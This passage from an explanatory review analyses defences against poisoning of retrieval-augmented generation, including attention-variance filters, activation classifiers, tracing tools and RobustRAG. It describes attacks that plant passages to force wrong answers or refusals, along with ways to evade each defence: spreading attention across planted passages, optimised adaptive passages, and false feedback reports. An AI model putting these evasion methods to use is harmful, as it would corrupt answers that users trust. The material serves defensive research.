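share(p) = 100 × score(p) ÷ sum of the scores of all the passages

Here α is the number of tokens counted in each passage. Choudhary and colleagues tried five, ten and all of them. With ten passages, the average share is always 10%, so the variance is the average squared distance from 10:

variance = sum of (share − 10)² ÷ 10

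Models tend to attend more to passages near the end of a prompt, so the filter first reorders the passages by attention to reduce this bias. If the variance of the attention shares is 26.2 or less, it deletes nothing. Otherwise it deletes the passage with the highest share, rescales the remaining shares to add up to 100, and recalculates the variance. It repeats this until the variance falls to the threshold or it has deleted as many passages as the operator assumes an attacker could have planted. The model then answers from the remaining passages.

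Choudhary and colleagues set the threshold by running Llama 2 on unpoisoned passages for RealtimeQA, a dataset of questions about current news, and taking one standard deviation above the average variance. Some clean sets will exceed this threshold. The researchers accept this because they consider missing a poisoned passage worse than losing a few benign ones.

Consider the mountain question with one planted passage, which draws 37% of the attention while the other nine draw 7% each. The planted passage is 27 points above the average and the others are 3 below it:

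variance = (27² + 9 × 3²) ÷ 10 = 81

The filter deletes the Fuji passage. Each of the remaining nine now has an 11.1% share, so the variance is zero and the process stops.

Now suppose the attacker plants two Fuji passages. They draw 20% each, and the other eight draw 7.5% each:

variance = (2 × 10² + 8 × 2.5²) ÷ 10 = 25

The filter deletes nothing, although the two planted passages together hold 40% of the attention, more than the single one did. The variance is close to the threshold, however. Calculating it the other common way, by dividing by nine instead of ten, gives 27.8, and the filter would start deleting passages.

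The same arithmetic covers any number of planted passages. If m of the ten each draw a share s, and the benign ones divide the rest equally, then:

variance = (s − 10)² × m ÷ (10 − m)

Setting this equal to 26.2 gives the most attention that planted passages can draw without any deletion.

| Planted passages out of ten | Largest share each | Largest share together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
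| 2 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 18% | 53% |
| 4 | 16% | 65% |

A single passage can draw two and a half times an equal share of the attention before the filter acts, and four passages can together hold nearly two thirds. An attack that plants several passages is therefore somewhat harder to detect, even if the attacker makes no effort to hide them.

### Knowing the corruption rate in advance

The operator's guess at the corruption rate sets the limit on how many passages the filter can delete. In the main tests the guess was exact, since one passage in ten was poisoned and the filter could delete one, but an operator in the field doesn't know the corruption rate.

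Suppose an attacker plants three passages that draw 22% of the attention each, while the other seven draw just under 5% each. The variance is about 62, so the filter deletes one planted passage. The remaining two now draw 28% each, and the variance rises to about 83. If the operator allows only one deletion, two poisoned passages remain among the nine that reach the model, whereas a limit of three would let the filter delete all three planted passages.

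A high allowance does little harm when attention is even, because the filter stops as soon as the variance drops. When attention is uneven for reasons other than poisoning, though, each extra deletion may remove a benign passage. The assumption that fewer than half of the passages are poisoned also caps the allowance at four in ten. At that rate, PoisonedRAG still succeeded on an average of 33% of multiple-choice RealtimeQA questions across the models with the filter in place.

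### A lone passage with the right answer

The first worked case can also be run without an attacker. One of the top ten passages names Mount Everest, and the other nine are about mountaineering in general. The model answers "Mount Everest" from that one passage, which takes 37% of the attention, while the others take 7% each. The variance is 81, as before, so the filter deletes the only passage with the right answer. The model then has to answer from memory or reply that it doesn't know.

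When only one benign passage states the correct answer, the attention figures cannot be used to distinguish it from a poisoned passage. The assumption that at least two benign passages do so is meant to rule this out, because they would share the attention, and if the filter deleted one, the other would remain.

The filter's false-positive rates give some indication of how often attention is uneven without an attack. Choudhary and colleagues counted a false positive whenever the filter deleted at least one passage for a clean question. At a threshold of 26.2, the rate averaged 24%, ranging from 9% for Llama 2 on multiple-choice RealtimeQA to 36% for both Llama 2 and Mistral on NQ. Raising the threshold to 40 cut the NQ rates only to 24% and 27%. Most of these deletions didn't change the answer, and clean accuracy fell by 4 to 6 points on average.

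### Accuracy and attack success in tests

The tests used 100 questions from each of three sets: RealtimeQA, its multiple-choice version, and NQ. Choudhary and colleagues retrieved ten passages per question with Google Search, then replaced or added material so that one of the ten was poisoned. They compared the filter with RobustRAG, which answers from each passage separately and combines the results. The table shows averages over the three sets under the PoisonedRAG attack, with the filter counting all tokens and RobustRAG combining answers by keyword.

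| Answering model | Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 72% | 55% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | RobustRAG | 55% | 53% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | Attention filter | 66% | 61% | 7% |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 66% | 59% | 17% |
| Llama 2 7B | RobustRAG | 56% | 52% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | Attention filter | 62% | 60% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | None | 66% | 52% | 19% |
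| GPT-4o | RobustRAG | 63% | 62% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | Attention filter | 59% | 57% | 6% |

The filter cut attack success by more than half with every model. RobustRAG cut it further, but it lost 11 to 17 points of clean accuracy with the two small models, where the filter did better. With GPT-4o, RobustRAG beat the filter on all three measures. The filter's advantage may therefore depend on small models being poor at answering from one passage at a time. With Llama 2, the filter raised robust accuracy by about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about five, so using it would reduce overall accuracy for an operator who expected few attacks.

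The filter helped much more against passages that explicitly instruct the model to give the target answer. On RealtimeQA with Llama 2, such a passage succeeded on 88% of questions without a defence and 5% with the filter, and robust accuracy rose from 6% to 60%. CorruptRAG, whose single passage presents the correct answer as outdated, was harder to stop. On the same questions and model, it succeeded 63% of the time without the filter and 39% with it.

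The number of tokens counted also matters, and no setting was best in every test. When Wikipedia replaced Google Search as the source for NQ, counting five tokens per passage limited the instruction attack's success rate to 6% with Llama 2, but clean accuracy fell from 46% to 34%. Counting all tokens kept clean accuracy at 46%, but the attack succeeded 46% of the time.

A much simpler rule did about as well against PoisonedRAG. Choudhary and colleagues ranked the passages by relevance with the ColBERTv2 model and deleted the top one, reasoning that a planted passage is usually the most relevant. Averaged over the three models and three sets, the attack succeeded 7% of the time with either this rule or the attention filter. The instruction attack succeeded 4% of the time with the rule and 8% with the filter, while RAG Paradox, another attack that plants false content, succeeded 11% of the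 time with the rule and 4% with the filter. The rule needs no attention weights, but it always deletes a passage, so when none are poisoned it would delete the one most likely to help.

The planted passages may also have been easier to catch than a real attacker's. Choudhary and colleagues stated the false claim twice in each one, to make the attack stronger while keeping the passage about as long as a benign one. The repetition also doubles the number of tokens that carry the target answer, which are the tokens the filter relies on. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* lists such repetition among the cues that could make a defence look better than it is, but the filter is not one of the ten defences it reran, so the size of any effect is unknown.

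Running the filter before RobustRAG cut attack success to 1.2% on average. Accuracy was then close to that of RobustRAG alone, which was lower than the filter's on small models. With Mistral on the multiple-choice questions, robust accuracy under the PoisonedRAG attack was 73% with the filter alone and 58% with both.

### A trained classifier in place of the threshold

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) avoid the fixed threshold in *When Context Bites*. Their detector, D-SCAN, first divides the attention each passage receives by the passage's length, so that long passages don't score higher just for being long. It then calculates the entropy of this attention, which is highest when attention is spread evenly and falls as it concentrates. A small classifier uses entropy, variance and related figures for passages and individual tokens to predict whether the answer came from a poisoned set of passages.

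Ren and colleagues tested D-SCAN on Llama 3.1 8B with five passages, two of them planted by PoisonedRAG's method. A variance threshold can work poorly in this case because two passages share the attention. They report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is chance. D-SCAN reached 0.93 on 2Wiki, 0.83 on HotpotQA and 0.91 on Musique, whose questions all require several documents. It also detected attacks that failed to change the answer, though less well than successful ones.

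Those figures come from ten sampled answers per question. Sampling one answer is more realistic for a system that has to reply quickly, and the figures then fall to between 0.80 and 0.88. The classifier also needs labelled examples of poisoned answers, so it learns from known attacks.

The audit in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* raises a more serious doubt about the test data. The poisoned passages were 119 to 162 words long, while the clean ones were fixed at 100 words, so word count alone separates them with a score of 0.999. D-SCAN judges whole answers and corrects for length, so its scores aren't directly comparable with that one. Still, a good result on data this easy to separate by length doesn't establish that the attention pattern itself reveals poison.

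### Hiding from the filter, and what it costs

Choudhary and colleagues also built an attack against their own filter that violates its assumption that a passage which controls the answer must leave an uneven attention pattern. The attacker has the model's weights and knows the question and the benign passages that will appear beside the planted one. An automated search adjusts a planted passage that already works so that it draws less conspicuous attention but keeps its effect.

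They ran two versions of the search against Llama 2 and Mistral on 20 questions from each of the three sets, preferring questions on which earlier attacks had succeeded. The attack succeeded on 22% of questions on average, ranging from 10% to 35% (two to seven of the 20 questions) across tests. The filter therefore stopped most attacks, even on questions chosen to favour the attacker. However, it restored few correct answers. Robust accuracy averaged 35%, so more than two in five questions got neither the target answer nor the right one.

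The search took between 6,200 and 18,600 seconds per question on one H100, a high-end AI chip. At the slowest rate, 20 questions took 4.3 days. The search took roughly a thousand times as long as PoisonedRAG. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that effective attacks that need little compute remain detectable.

Computing time limits an attacker with many targets, since a thousand questions at the slowest rate would take about 215 days on one chip, though more chips can handle more questions at once. It is much less of a limit for an attacker with one valuable question, such as which company's product is safe. Five hours of computing is a small expense for that attacker, who runs the search only once because the passage stays in the collection. Getting the right access is probably a stronger barrier than computing time, because the search depends on the particular model and the particular benign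 passages, and a change to either may make the poisoned passage ineffective.

Neither barrier protects against attacks that avoid the search. Planting two passages instead of one already spreads the model's attention and takes almost no extra effort. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the false claim across passages so that none states it in full. Without access to the model's internals, the attack succeeded on 72% of NQ questions against an attention-based filter. Choudhary and colleagues measured the effort needed for one way to evade the filter, and an easier way appeared within months of the ICML paper.

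### Leaving each passage out in turn

Attention is only a proxy for influence, but influence can be measured directly: remove a passage, answer again and compare. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, do this for every retrieved passage. (Two unrelated works share the name, a benchmark of misleading passages and a filter that scores parts of passages.) The model first answers with all k passages, then k more times, each time with a different passage missing. Each passage receives a score:

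score = (1 − similarity) + 0.5 × drop in uncertainty

Similarity measures how close the full answer is in meaning to the answer written without the passage. The drop in the model's uncertainty when the passage is removed is estimated from the probabilities it gave to the tokens it wrote, and counts as zero if uncertainty rises. The defence deletes the highest-scoring passage.

With one Fuji passage among ten, the full answer might be "Mount Fuji". Leaving out any benign passage doesn't change the answer, so the similarity is 1 and that passage's score is near zero. Leaving out the Fuji passage changes the answer to "Mount Everest". If the similarity between those answers is 0.6, the Fuji passage scores at least 0.4 and the defence deletes it. This method doesn't use attention weights, so an attacker can't evade it by evening them out. In principle it should catch the passages that evade the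 attention filter, though Kumar and colleagues leave attacks optimised with access to the model outside their scope.

The two cases that are hard for the attention filter are also hard for this method. With two Fuji passages, leaving out one leaves the other to produce the same answer, so both score near zero. Kumar and colleagues call the method "structurally blind" to such coalitions when it makes a single pass. Their code includes a version that deletes one passage and tests again, but they haven't measured it, and it can still fail at the first step if neither passage stands out. With one Everest passage and nine about mountaineering, leaving out the Everest passage changes the answer, so this honest passage gets the highest score. Measuring influence more accurately wouldn't fix this, because honest passages can also be influential.

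The uncertainty term is meant to help with that second problem. Kumar and colleagues reason that removing a planted passage makes the model surer, while removing a good one does not. But Ren and colleagues found that poisoned passages made Llama 3.1 8B more confident, and its answers varied less across ten samples. Removing such a passage would make the model less sure, so the uncertainty term would be zero and only the change in the answer would count. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a confident falsehood can have this effect, and that a date wrong by one year may barely change the similarity. They haven't finished testing the two terms separately.

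Their results are good, but the attack was weak. They tested GPT-4o-mini with five passages per question, at most one of them poisoned. A language model wrote the poisoned passage by altering a correct one. On NQ, attacks succeeded 3% to 10% of the time without the defence and never succeeded with it in the completed runs. Each condition had only 33 to 190 questions, so the defence had at most about 19 successful attacks to stop. They didn't test PoisonedRAG, which is far more effective against the same model.

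### Computing cost and access to closed models

The attention filter needs one answer before it can measure attention, and a second if it deletes a passage. Leaving out each passage in turn takes k + 1 answers for k passages, so 6 with five passages and 11 with ten. Deleting a single passage requires no further call, because the model has already answered without it. An operator who runs the model locally can generate the extra answers together, so the process takes about as long as two rounds of writing, but one who uses a provider that charges per call pays for every answer. Kumar and colleagues suggest saving the method for high-stakes questions or answers the model is unsure of.

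Leaving out passages takes more computation than the attention filter but needs less access to the model. It requires only the model's text and the probabilities of its tokens, and the similarity term needs only the text. The attention filter needs the weights inside the model, which providers of closed models such as GPT-4o don't expose. In their preprint, Choudhary and colleagues get around this by computing the attention with an open model, Mistral 7B. The filter deleted passages on that basis, and GPT-4o answered from the rest. The GPT-4o rows in the table above come from this setup.

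Using Mistral as a stand-in for GPT-4o works if a passage that dominates one model's answer also dominates the other's. That is plausible for PoisonedRAG, whose passages state the target answer in plain words, but less certain for passages tailored to GPT-4o. The stand-in also makes the adaptive attack easier, because anyone can download Mistral's weights and look for wording that draws little of its attention. The attacker would still need that wording to work on GPT-4o, but could test it through the paid interface.

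## Detecting poison from activations, and tracing it afterwards

The model uses its attention weights to combine information from the whole prompt into new numbers, called activations. Llama 2 7B computes 4,096 of them for every token in each of its 32 layers. Just before the model starts its answer, the activations of the last prompt token summarise the question and all the passages. But the passages are already mixed together by then, so these activations don't show which passage contributed what.

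### RevPRAG: classifying an answer by its activations

In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) recorded the last token's activations in every layer. They expected these activations to differ depending on whether the model was about to repeat a planted answer or give the correct one, and they trained a classifier to tell the two cases apart.

Tan and colleagues took 3,000 questions each from NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO and attacked half of them. GPT-4 generated the incorrect target answers, and PoisonedRAG or one of two other attacks supplied the planted texts. They counted a case as poisoned if the model retrieved planted text and gave the target answer, and as clean if it retrieved accurate text and answered correctly. They used 70% of the cases for training, 20% for testing and 10% as labelled reference examples.

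A neural network compresses each set of activations into a short vector. In training it receives three cases at a time: an anchor, another case of the same class, and one of the opposite class. It adjusts itself to reduce this loss:

loss = max(distance to same class − distance to opposite class + margin, 0)

With a margin of 1, an anchor at distance 2 from an example of its own class and 5 from an example of the other class has a loss of max(2 − 5 + 1, 0) = 0, so nothing needs to change. If the example from the other class is only 2.5 away, the loss is 0.5, and training pushes it away from the anchor.

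To classify a new answer, RevPRAG compresses the model's activations in the same way, finds the nearest reference example and copies its label. If the model is about to answer "Mount Fuji" and the nearest example is poisoned, RevPRAG flags the answer. This takes about two milliseconds.

The table gives the true positive rate (the share of successful attacks that RevPRAG flagged), then the false positive rate (the share of correct answers it flagged). For each question, the attacker planted five texts and the system fetched five.

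| Answering model | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL 1.5B | 98.2% / 0.6% | 97.2% / 1.6% | 98.8% / 0.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.4% / 0.6% | 98.5% / 6.1% | 98.9% / 1.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.5% / 1.9% | 97.7% / 2.2% | 99.9% / 0.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.6% / 0.9% | 97.3% / 1.7% | 97.8% / 1.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 98.9% / 1.9% | 97.0% / 7.0% | 99.3% / 2.5% |

When attackers planted one text instead of five, RevPRAG still detected 97% to 99% of successful attacks on HotpotQA, with false positive rates of 2% to 5%. The highest false positive rate in any test was 7.5%, for Llama 2 7B with a different retriever. All five models are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

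### What the classifier may have learned

Like the Attention-Variance Filter, RevPRAG needs access to the model's internals. It also needs examples of the attack it will face. Tan and colleagues propose collecting new training data as new attacks appear, but they don't report training on one attack and testing on another. Because RevPRAG copies the nearest label, it always assigns one of its two labels, even to an attack unlike anything in the reference set.

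The most doubtful assumption is that a poisoned answer leaves a different activation pattern from an honest answer that follows the passages. In the earlier example, the model never learned the company's limit on travel expenses in training. One prompt contains an honest passage giving £80, and the other contains a planted passage that differs only in giving £60. The activations depend only on the prompt and the model's weights, and neither indicates which figure is true. A detector that relies on activations alone therefore cannot separate the honest answer from the poisoned one unless the attacker writes differently from the company.

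Facts that changed after training raise the opposite problem. If RevPRAG works by detecting contradictions between a passage and the model's memory, it will flag correct updates as well as planted passages. Tan and colleagues report no test on correct answers that were new to the model, so the false positive rates in the table may not hold for such answers.

Some evidence suggests that RevPRAG detects the attack's style instead. It works about as well on GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, as on Llama 3 8B. GPT2-XL presumably learned far fewer of the answers in training, so fewer planted claims would contradict what it learned. PoisonedRAG's basic version also puts the question in front of every planted text, so a poisoned prompt repeats the question up to five times. A classifier that reads only the retrieved text nearly matched RevPRAG on HotpotQA with Llama 3 8B, catching 95.6% of attacks with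 a false positive rate of 1.8%, against 97.3% and 1.7% for RevPRAG. On NQ, the classifier's false positive rate was 6.3%, against 0.9% for RevPRAG, so activations probably help.

### One attacked question in 10,000

Half of the cases in these tests were attacks, which is far more than most operators would expect. Suppose an attacker targets one question in 10,000 and always succeeds against an undefended system. A detector with a true positive rate of 98% and a false positive rate of 1% then handles a million questions:

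- 100 questions are under attack, and 98 of them raise a real alarm.
- 999,900 questions are clean, and 1% of them, or 9,999, raise a false alarm.

Of 10,097 alarms, 98 are real, which is just under 1%. The same detector on a test set that is half attacks would be right in 99% of its alarms. In general, if r is the share of questions under attack:

share of alarms that are real = r × TPR ÷ (r × TPR + (1 − r) × FPR)

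where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. At a false positive rate of 7.5%, about one alarm in 770 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

Tests of this size can't establish such a low false alarm rate. A fifth of the 3,000 cases is 600, and half of those are clean, which gives 300 clean answers per dataset. Even with no false alarms, 300 answers would show only that the rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean answers without a false alarm.

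### What to do with a flagged answer

RevPRAG's verdict applies to the whole answer and doesn't identify the passage responsible. Tan and colleagues leave what to do next to the operator, who can refuse to answer, answer without retrieval, or trace the planted passages and delete them. Other designs use gates that tie a verdict to a fixed action.

The choice matters most against denial-of-service attacks, in which the planted text makes the model refuse to answer, for instance by leading it to reply that it can't provide false information. A company might want to stop an assistant from answering questions about a rival's product or a safety recall.

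If the system refuses whenever the detector raises an alarm, this attacker can succeed with any text that triggers the detector, even if that text would not make the model itself refuse. This policy also turns 98% of successful attempts to plant a lie into refusals, which are better than lies but still leave the user without an answer. At the rates above, the system would refuse about 100 honest questions for every lie it stopped.

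Answering without retrieval helps only if the model already knows the answer. If asked about a company's own documents, the model would mostly have to say it doesn't know, so the attacker again gets a refusal. If asked about a fact that has changed, it would give the old answer, which suits an attacker who wants to hide the update from users.

Only tracing and deleting the poisoned documents can restore the system's normal answers while keeping retrieval. This takes longer, though, and most tracing methods start only after someone has noticed a bad answer.

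### RAGForensics: asking a model about each passage

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built RAGForensics, described in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, for an operator who has a question and the wrong answer that a user reported. It retrieves the top-k passages again and asks a language model, for each one separately, whether the passage is meant to induce the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is correct. It removes the flagged passages and searches again until it has found k benign ones.

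Suppose a user reports "Mount Fuji" as the answer to the mountain question, the system fetches five passages, and the collection holds five Fuji passages.

1. The search returns four Fuji passages and one on Everest. RAGForensics removes the four and counts one benign passage.
2. The next search returns the same Everest passage, the fifth Fuji passage and three new benign ones. RAGForensics removes the Fuji passage and has four benign passages.
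3. The last search returns those four and one more benign passage, which makes five, so the process stops.

The repeated search matters because the fifth Fuji passage was not among the original five. If the operator had deleted only the passages the model read, the fifth Fuji passage would have moved up to replace one of them.

RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of benign ones when GPT-4o-mini did both the answering and the judging. These figures cover three attacks on NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. The researchers also tried to mislead the judging model by adding a sentence that claimed the text leads to the correct answer, or by inserting the correct answer itself. This raised the share of missed texts to at most 4.7%.

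Some wrong answers don't come from an attack, so RAGForensics reruns the original question after the deletions and attributes the error to the model if the same wrong answer comes back. It can't trace attacks that aim to cause random errors, because the reported answer then has no clear link to any one passage.

### RAGOrigin: three scores for each passage

Refusals are a harder case for RAGForensics. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, tests RAGForensics against four denial-of-service attacks and compares it with a new method, RAGOrigin. The table shows results on NQ with GPT-4o-mini and five planted texts per question.

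| Attack | Attacker's goal | Planted texts RAGForensics missed | Attack success after RAGForensics | Attack success after RAGOrigin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | A wrong answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jamming | A refusal | 61% | 68% | 0% |
| BadRAG | A refusal | 79% | 78% | 0% |
| Phantom | A refusal | 79% | 90% | 0% |
| AgentPoison | A refusal | 80% | 93% | 0% |

The researchers attribute the failures to instructions in the planted texts that mislead the judging model. RAGOrigin works in three steps, without having a model judge each passage.

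**Choosing which passages to examine.** RAGOrigin ranks the collection by similarity to the question and has the model answer from one batch of k passages at a time. It stops when half of the batches so far have failed to reproduce the reported answer. If k is five and the first batch holds five planted passages, the model answers "Mount Fuji" from that batch but not from the next, so RAGOrigin examines ten passages. If ten planted passages filled the first two batches, it would examine twenty.

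RAGOrigin gives each passage three scores: its similarity to the question, the probability a small open model assigns to the question's words after reading the passage, and the probability it assigns to the reported answer. It standardises each score by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, then takes the mean of the three.

RAGOrigin uses K-means to split the passages into two groups by their mean scores and flags the higher-scoring group, so the operator doesn't need to guess how many passages an attacker planted.

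In this example, five of ten passages are planted to promote the answer "Fuji". To keep the arithmetic simple, every raw score is either high (1) or low (0). One genuine passage restates the question and gives the answer "Mount Everest", so it scores high on both measures of relevance, as the Fuji passages do. The other four passages score low on every measure.

| Passages | Similarity | Question probability | Answer probability | Mean |
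|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 on Fuji | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1 honest page restating the question | 0.82 | 0.82 | −1.00 | 0.21 |
| 4 others | −1.22 | −1.22 | −1.00 | −1.15 |

K-means puts the honest page in the Fuji group because 0.21 is closer to 0.88 than to −1.15, so the operator would delete the best passage in the collection. This happens because two of the three scores measure relevance, and a good honest answer is relevant too.

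This seldom happened in the tests, where RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of benign texts and missed at most 1% of planted ones. But NQ has few benign passages that answer the question, and so few pages like this one. RAGOrigin also needs to examine more than the top five passages. When limited to those five, it missed up to 80% of planted texts, because K-means always makes two groups, even if all five passages are poisoned.

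Tracing one report took about two seconds on a server with eight high-end AI chips and cost at most $0.0004 in model fees. The researchers also designed three attacks against RAGOrigin, which added benign text, text aimed at another question, or a string optimised to lower the last two scores. RAGOrigin still classified at least 97% of texts correctly on NQ.

### RAGCharacter: finding the false phrase

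Deleting a whole passage discards useful text if the attacker inserted only one sentence into a long page. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) presents RAGCharacter, which looks for the words responsible for a suspect answer. It needs a log of the exact prompt and the answer, and it repeatedly hides part of the prompt and reruns the model.

In their example, the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model answers "Sydney". One retrieved passage names Canberra, another notes that Sydney is the largest city but not the capital, and a planted one gives Sydney as the capital. RAGCharacter narrows the search in stages:

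1. It hides the word "Sydney" in the highest-ranked passage that contains it. Here that is the honest passage about the largest city, so the wrong answer persists.
2. It hides whole passages in turn, up to five. Hiding the planted one stops the model from answering "Sydney".
3. It hides sentences inside that passage, up to five, and finds that "Australia's capital is Sydney" matters most.
4. It tests shorter phrases if necessary, then shrinks the best candidate by halves, for up to six steps.

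Cui and Liu measured the overlap between the text a method marks and the text the attacker planted, dividing the number of characters in both by the number in either. Against PoisonedRAG, RAGCharacter's overlap averaged 0.87 on NQ and 0.80 on MS-MARCO across six models. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin scored 0.07 on NQ, largely because they mark whole passages and the false claim is a small part of each. A version of RAGForensics adapted to pick out phrases scored 0.29 on NQ with four open models, compared with 0.88 for RAGCharacter.

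RAGCharacter searches only the passages in the logged prompt, so a planted passage that ranked just below them stays in the collection. It also relies partly on finding the wrong answer's words in a passage, and Cui and Liu acknowledge that this may make it better at catching attacks that state the false claim outright.

By default, tracing starts only when the answer matches text in a retrieved passage, so a refusal normally doesn't trigger it. In the same tests, GPT-5-mini declined to answer 88% to 97% of attacked questions, while GPT-4o-mini declined 21% to 49%. GPT-5-mini might have declined some of these questions even without an attack. But an attacker who wanted GPT-5-mini not to answer would have succeeded on nearly every question, and RAGCharacter would have had almost nothing to trace.

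### TRACE: looking for the answer before anyone reports it

The other three methods need a suspect answer. TRACE, from *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (June 2026), runs before the model answers and is designed to identify the attacker's target. It measures token influence, which is how much a small change to a token's internal representation would change the probability of a chosen output.

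TRACE first uses the phrase "Yes, the answer is:" as the chosen output. It takes the five most influential tokens in each passage, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question, and joins neighbouring tokens into phrases. It keeps any phrase that occurs in at least four of the five passages. It then uses each remaining phrase as the chosen output and finds the three most influential tokens in every passage. If the same token from the phrase is among them in at least three passages, TRACE raises an alarm.

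With five Fuji passages, "Fuji" should pass both stages, giving the operator both a warning and the probable target answer. With one Fuji passage among five, "Fuji" fails at the first count. On average across three small open models and three datasets, TRACE caught 88% of attacks that planted all five passages, with a false positive rate of 13%. It caught 10% when one of the five passages was planted. Looser thresholds raised that to 68%, but they make false alarms more likely.

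Benign passages that agree with each other can trigger the same alarm. On 17 questions where at least three benign passages supported the correct answer, the false positive rate was 39%. With the thresholds fixed, the false positive rate also rose from 13% with five passages to 58% with ten and 85% with twenty, because a word has more chances to recur. The original mountain example, with six benign Everest passages out of ten, is therefore likely to raise an alarm.

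If one question in 10,000 were attacked, even the 13% rate would produce about 1,500 false alarms for every correct one. *Tracing Target Answers* acknowledges that false alarms outnumber correct ones when attacks are rare, and recommends using TRACE to screen answers before a closer check, not to block them automatically.

| Method | Starts from | Access it needs | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
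| RAGForensics | A reported wrong answer | The collection and any capable model | Planted passages, including some the model never read |
| RAGOrigin | A reported wrong answer or refusal | The collection, the retriever, the answering model and a small open model | Planted passages, including some the model never read |
| RAGCharacter | A suspect answer and the logged prompt | Repeated calls to the answering model | A phrase in a passage the model read |
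| TRACE | The retrieved passages | The answering model's weights | A poisoned set and its probable target answer |

### False reports

RAGForensics, RAGOrigin and RAGCharacter all assume that people report bad answers honestly. Suppose someone reports the true travel limit, £80, as an error. RAGForensics tells its judging model to ignore whether the answer is correct, so the model should flag every honest passage that gives £80. The check for whether the model itself caused the error wouldn't help, because the model can't answer £80 without those passages, and the changed answer would look like proof of an attack. A false report should fail when the model knows the answer from memory, as with Mount Everest, because removing the passages wouldn't change the answer.

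If deletion is automatic, anyone with access to the feedback button could remove true passages, even without write access to the collection. An operator can prevent this by having a person check the reported answer against a trusted source before deleting anything.

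## Isolating passages and counting their answers

Isolation splits the retrieved passages between separate model calls, which limits how far a planted passage can affect the model's use of the others. RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues posted in May 2024, was the first defence against poisoned retrieval with a mathematical guarantee. Without labelling any passage as planted, it limits how many of the separate answers an attacker can control, then combines the answers so that a few bad ones can't decide the result.

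### Groups and separate answers

RobustRAG splits the k retrieved passages into groups of ω neighbours in the search ranking:

number of groups = k ÷ ω, rounded up

With ten passages, groups of one give ten answers, and groups of three give four, the last from a single leftover passage. Putting all ten passages in one group is ordinary RAG. Each passage belongs to only one group, so an attacker who plants two passages can corrupt at most two answers.

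Larger groups give the model more text for each answer, but they weaken this limit. With groups of three, one planted passage can spoil the answer it shares with two clean passages, and two planted passages can corrupt two of the four answers. Xiang and colleagues used groups of one in their main tests.

For each group, the model receives the question, the passages and an instruction to answer from them, or to reply "I don't know" if they contain nothing relevant. Letting the model abstain keeps useless passages out of the count. In the mountain example, it should abstain on the passages about mountaineering. If it had to answer, it might guess, and its guesses would count as votes.

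For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG counts the answers and returns the most common one. Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest", "Sagarmatha" (its Nepali name) and "Everest is the highest" are all correct answers to the same question but don't match. Xiang and colleagues designed two methods for combining such answers.

### Counting keywords

The keyword method needs only the text of the answers, so it works with any model. It extracts the informative words from each answer, such as names, nouns, numbers and adjectives, along with phrases made of neighbouring informative words. Each answer adds at most one to a keyword's count, so a planted passage gains nothing by repeating "Fuji" ten times. RobustRAG keeps every keyword whose count reaches a threshold:

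threshold = min(α × n, β)

Here n is the number of answers that aren't abstentions, α is a fraction and β is a cap. RobustRAG sorts the surviving keywords alphabetically and gives them to the model with the question but not the passages. The model then writes the final answer.

Suppose that α = 0.3 and β = 3, as in the first version of the paper. Six of the ten passages lead to "Mount Everest", one planted passage leads to "Mount Fuji", and three lead to "I don't know". Then n is 7 and the threshold is min(2.1, 3) = 2.1. "Everest" has a count of 6 and is kept. "Fuji" has a count of 1, so it is dropped and not passed to the model that writes the final answer.

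Now suppose that three passages lead to Everest, three planted ones lead to Fuji and four lead to abstentions. With n at 6, the threshold is 1.8, so both names survive. The final call receives a list containing "Everest", "Fuji" and "Mount" without their counts. It will probably choose Everest, because the model learned that answer in training. If the question were about a company's travel limit and the surviving keywords were "£60" and "£80", the model would have no basis for choosing between them.

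RobustRAG lowers its threshold when more passages abstain, so that it keeps rare but useful answers. If one passage names Everest and the other nine abstain, the threshold is 0.3 and "Everest" survives. The Attention-Variance Filter could delete the same passage for drawing too much attention. But a low threshold also helps a lone planted answer survive. The table shows how many honest passages must name Everest before RobustRAG drops "Fuji", assuming that all other passages abstain and β is 3.

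| Planted answers naming Fuji | Everest answers needed, α = 0.3 | Everest answers needed, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 9, which is impossible with ten passages |
| 3 or more | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The last row follows from the cap of 3 on the threshold, which means a word in three planted answers always survives. An operator who expects several planted passages has to raise both settings, which also removes more honest keywords. The current version of RobustRAG uses α = 0.2, so with ten passages it reliably removes an invented word only if just one planted answer contains it.

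### Adding up next-token probabilities

Keywords are enough for a short answer but lose much of a long one, such as a biography. The decoding method combines the groups' predictions while the model is writing. It first discards groups for which the model is at least 99% likely to say "I don't know". At each step, every remaining group gives a probability for each possible next token. RobustRAG adds these up across the groups and compares the two tokens with the highest totals:

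If the gap between the top two totals is greater than η, write the top token.

Otherwise, write the token the model would choose without any passages.

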